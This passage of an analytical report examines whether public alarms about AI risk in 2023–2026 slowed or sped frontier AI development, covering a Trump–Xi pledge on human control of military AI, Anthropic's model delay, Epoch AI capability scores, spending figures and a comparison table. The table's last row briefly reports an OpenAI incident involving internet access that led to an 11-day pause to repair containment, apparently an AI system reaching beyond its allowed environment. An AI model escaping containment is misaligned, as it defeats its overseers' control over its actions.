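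The most definite result concerned military decisions. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in those that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends one that Xi and Biden made in 2024, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it doesn't affect how fast either country develops AI.

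Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" and said the problem with the technology was that it might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but notes that he gave no details or date. Possible causes of the change include the technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and the opposition to unlimited building of data centres that voters of both parties had shown in that month's midterm elections.

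Trump was no less competitive than before. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) and promised to keep encouraging data centres in the United States. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

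Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thought that the United States wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. That seems fair, since the chip rules are meant to slow a rival and don't limit how fast American developers can move.

### Anthropic's delay and the proposals of November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next flagship model. This delay is the best candidate for a case where one company paused because of evidence about another. Amodei said that no incident at Anthropic had prompted it, and in September he had named OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But Anthropic had had its own break-ins that year and may have needed the time anyway. UA.News reports that the company had repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive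 models to isolated computing clusters. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. If the company trained three such models a year, its researchers would go without the newest one for 42 days a year. They could still use its predecessor, so the loss would be much smaller than 42 days of research. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit.

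Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) directed its proposals mainly at Congress. It called for a law requiring developers to assess risks before each training run and letting a regulator forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News. Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and revising the limits over time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could impose these rules on its rivals, and Congress had not enacted them by early December.

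### What the measures of pace show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. The scores below come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last column is derived from those scores.

| Model | Release | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
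| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The faster rate in the last row, which mostly covers the period after the superintelligence statement of October 2025, is weak evidence of acceleration. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5 may have scored a little low for its date. Measured directly from o1 to Astra, the rate is 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimated about 15 points a year from data that ended in December 2025, and 14 from data that ran to September 2026. If developers had sped up after October 2025, the later estimate should have been higher.

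Progress did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was thirteen months after the pause letter and eleven after the extinction statement, long enough for a company that was alarmed or interested by them to plan and train a new model. But 2024 also brought much more money and the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Either could explain the change.

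Spending grew in much the same way. The Financial Times counted $151 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the 2025 figure at $410 billion. Spending grew by 63 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, and the companies planned growth of 77 percent for 2026. In July 2026, the month of the break-in, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to about $200 billion. Companies order chips and buildings many months ahead, and Amazon and Alphabet both had customers waiting for more computing power, so there is no reason to think the alarm led them to raise their plans.

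A slowdown large enough to matter would eventually be clear. Suppose that models reach a critical level 15 points above Astra's score. At 15 points a year that takes one year, so gaining the extra year that Amodei hoped for would mean halving the rate to 7.5 points a year. After six months, the best model would be nearly 4 points below the old trend. If alarm had instead doubled the rate, the best model would be 7.5 points above it. Spending plans would also provide evidence. Cancelled orders would suggest restraint, while sudden increases that companies justified by a rival's incident would suggest haste.

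The pauses so far are too short to detect in the scores. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, or about 1 point of progress at the usual rate, and Anthropic's six-week pause equals about 1.7 points. Epoch AI's scores for o1 differ by 0.4 points between editions of its tables. A delay at one company may not affect the best score if another company holds the record. OpenAI released Astra, the latest model in these figures, before Amodei's essay and the September pause. The scores show neither a speedup nor a slowdown, and the first models that could show one will probably appear in 2027.

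### The alarms compared

| Alarm | Slowing response | Speeding response | Reason given | Evidence that the alarm was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None by developers | Google merged its laboratories | Faster progress in AI | Very weak; ChatGPT explains the merger |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Promises to test models, but no limit on pace | Investment kept growing | Safety for the promises, expected profit for the investment | Weak for the promises, which officials were already seeking; none for the investment |
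| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None by developers | OpenAI set targets for automated research; Microsoft formed a superintelligence team | The benefits of more capable AI | Very weak; a restructuring and a new contract explain the timing |
| Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest run; Anthropic paused riskier work | OpenAI released Astra in September | Time to secure research systems | Strong for OpenAI's pause, moderate for Anthropic's; none for the launch |
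| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | None separable from the response to the break-in | None known | None | Very weak |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | None known | None; Bessent refused to pause | China would not pause | Very weak; the policy was older |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | OpenAI offered access to evaluators; Anthropic later delayed a model | Xu suggested that Chinese developers speed up | Safety work must keep pace; Chinese developers could not yet feel the risks | Strong for OpenAI's offer, moderate for the delay; weak for any change of pace in China |
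| OpenAI's internet access incident, September 2026 | OpenAI paused its most capable models for 11 days | None known | Time to repair containment | Strong, but OpenAI was responding to its own incident |
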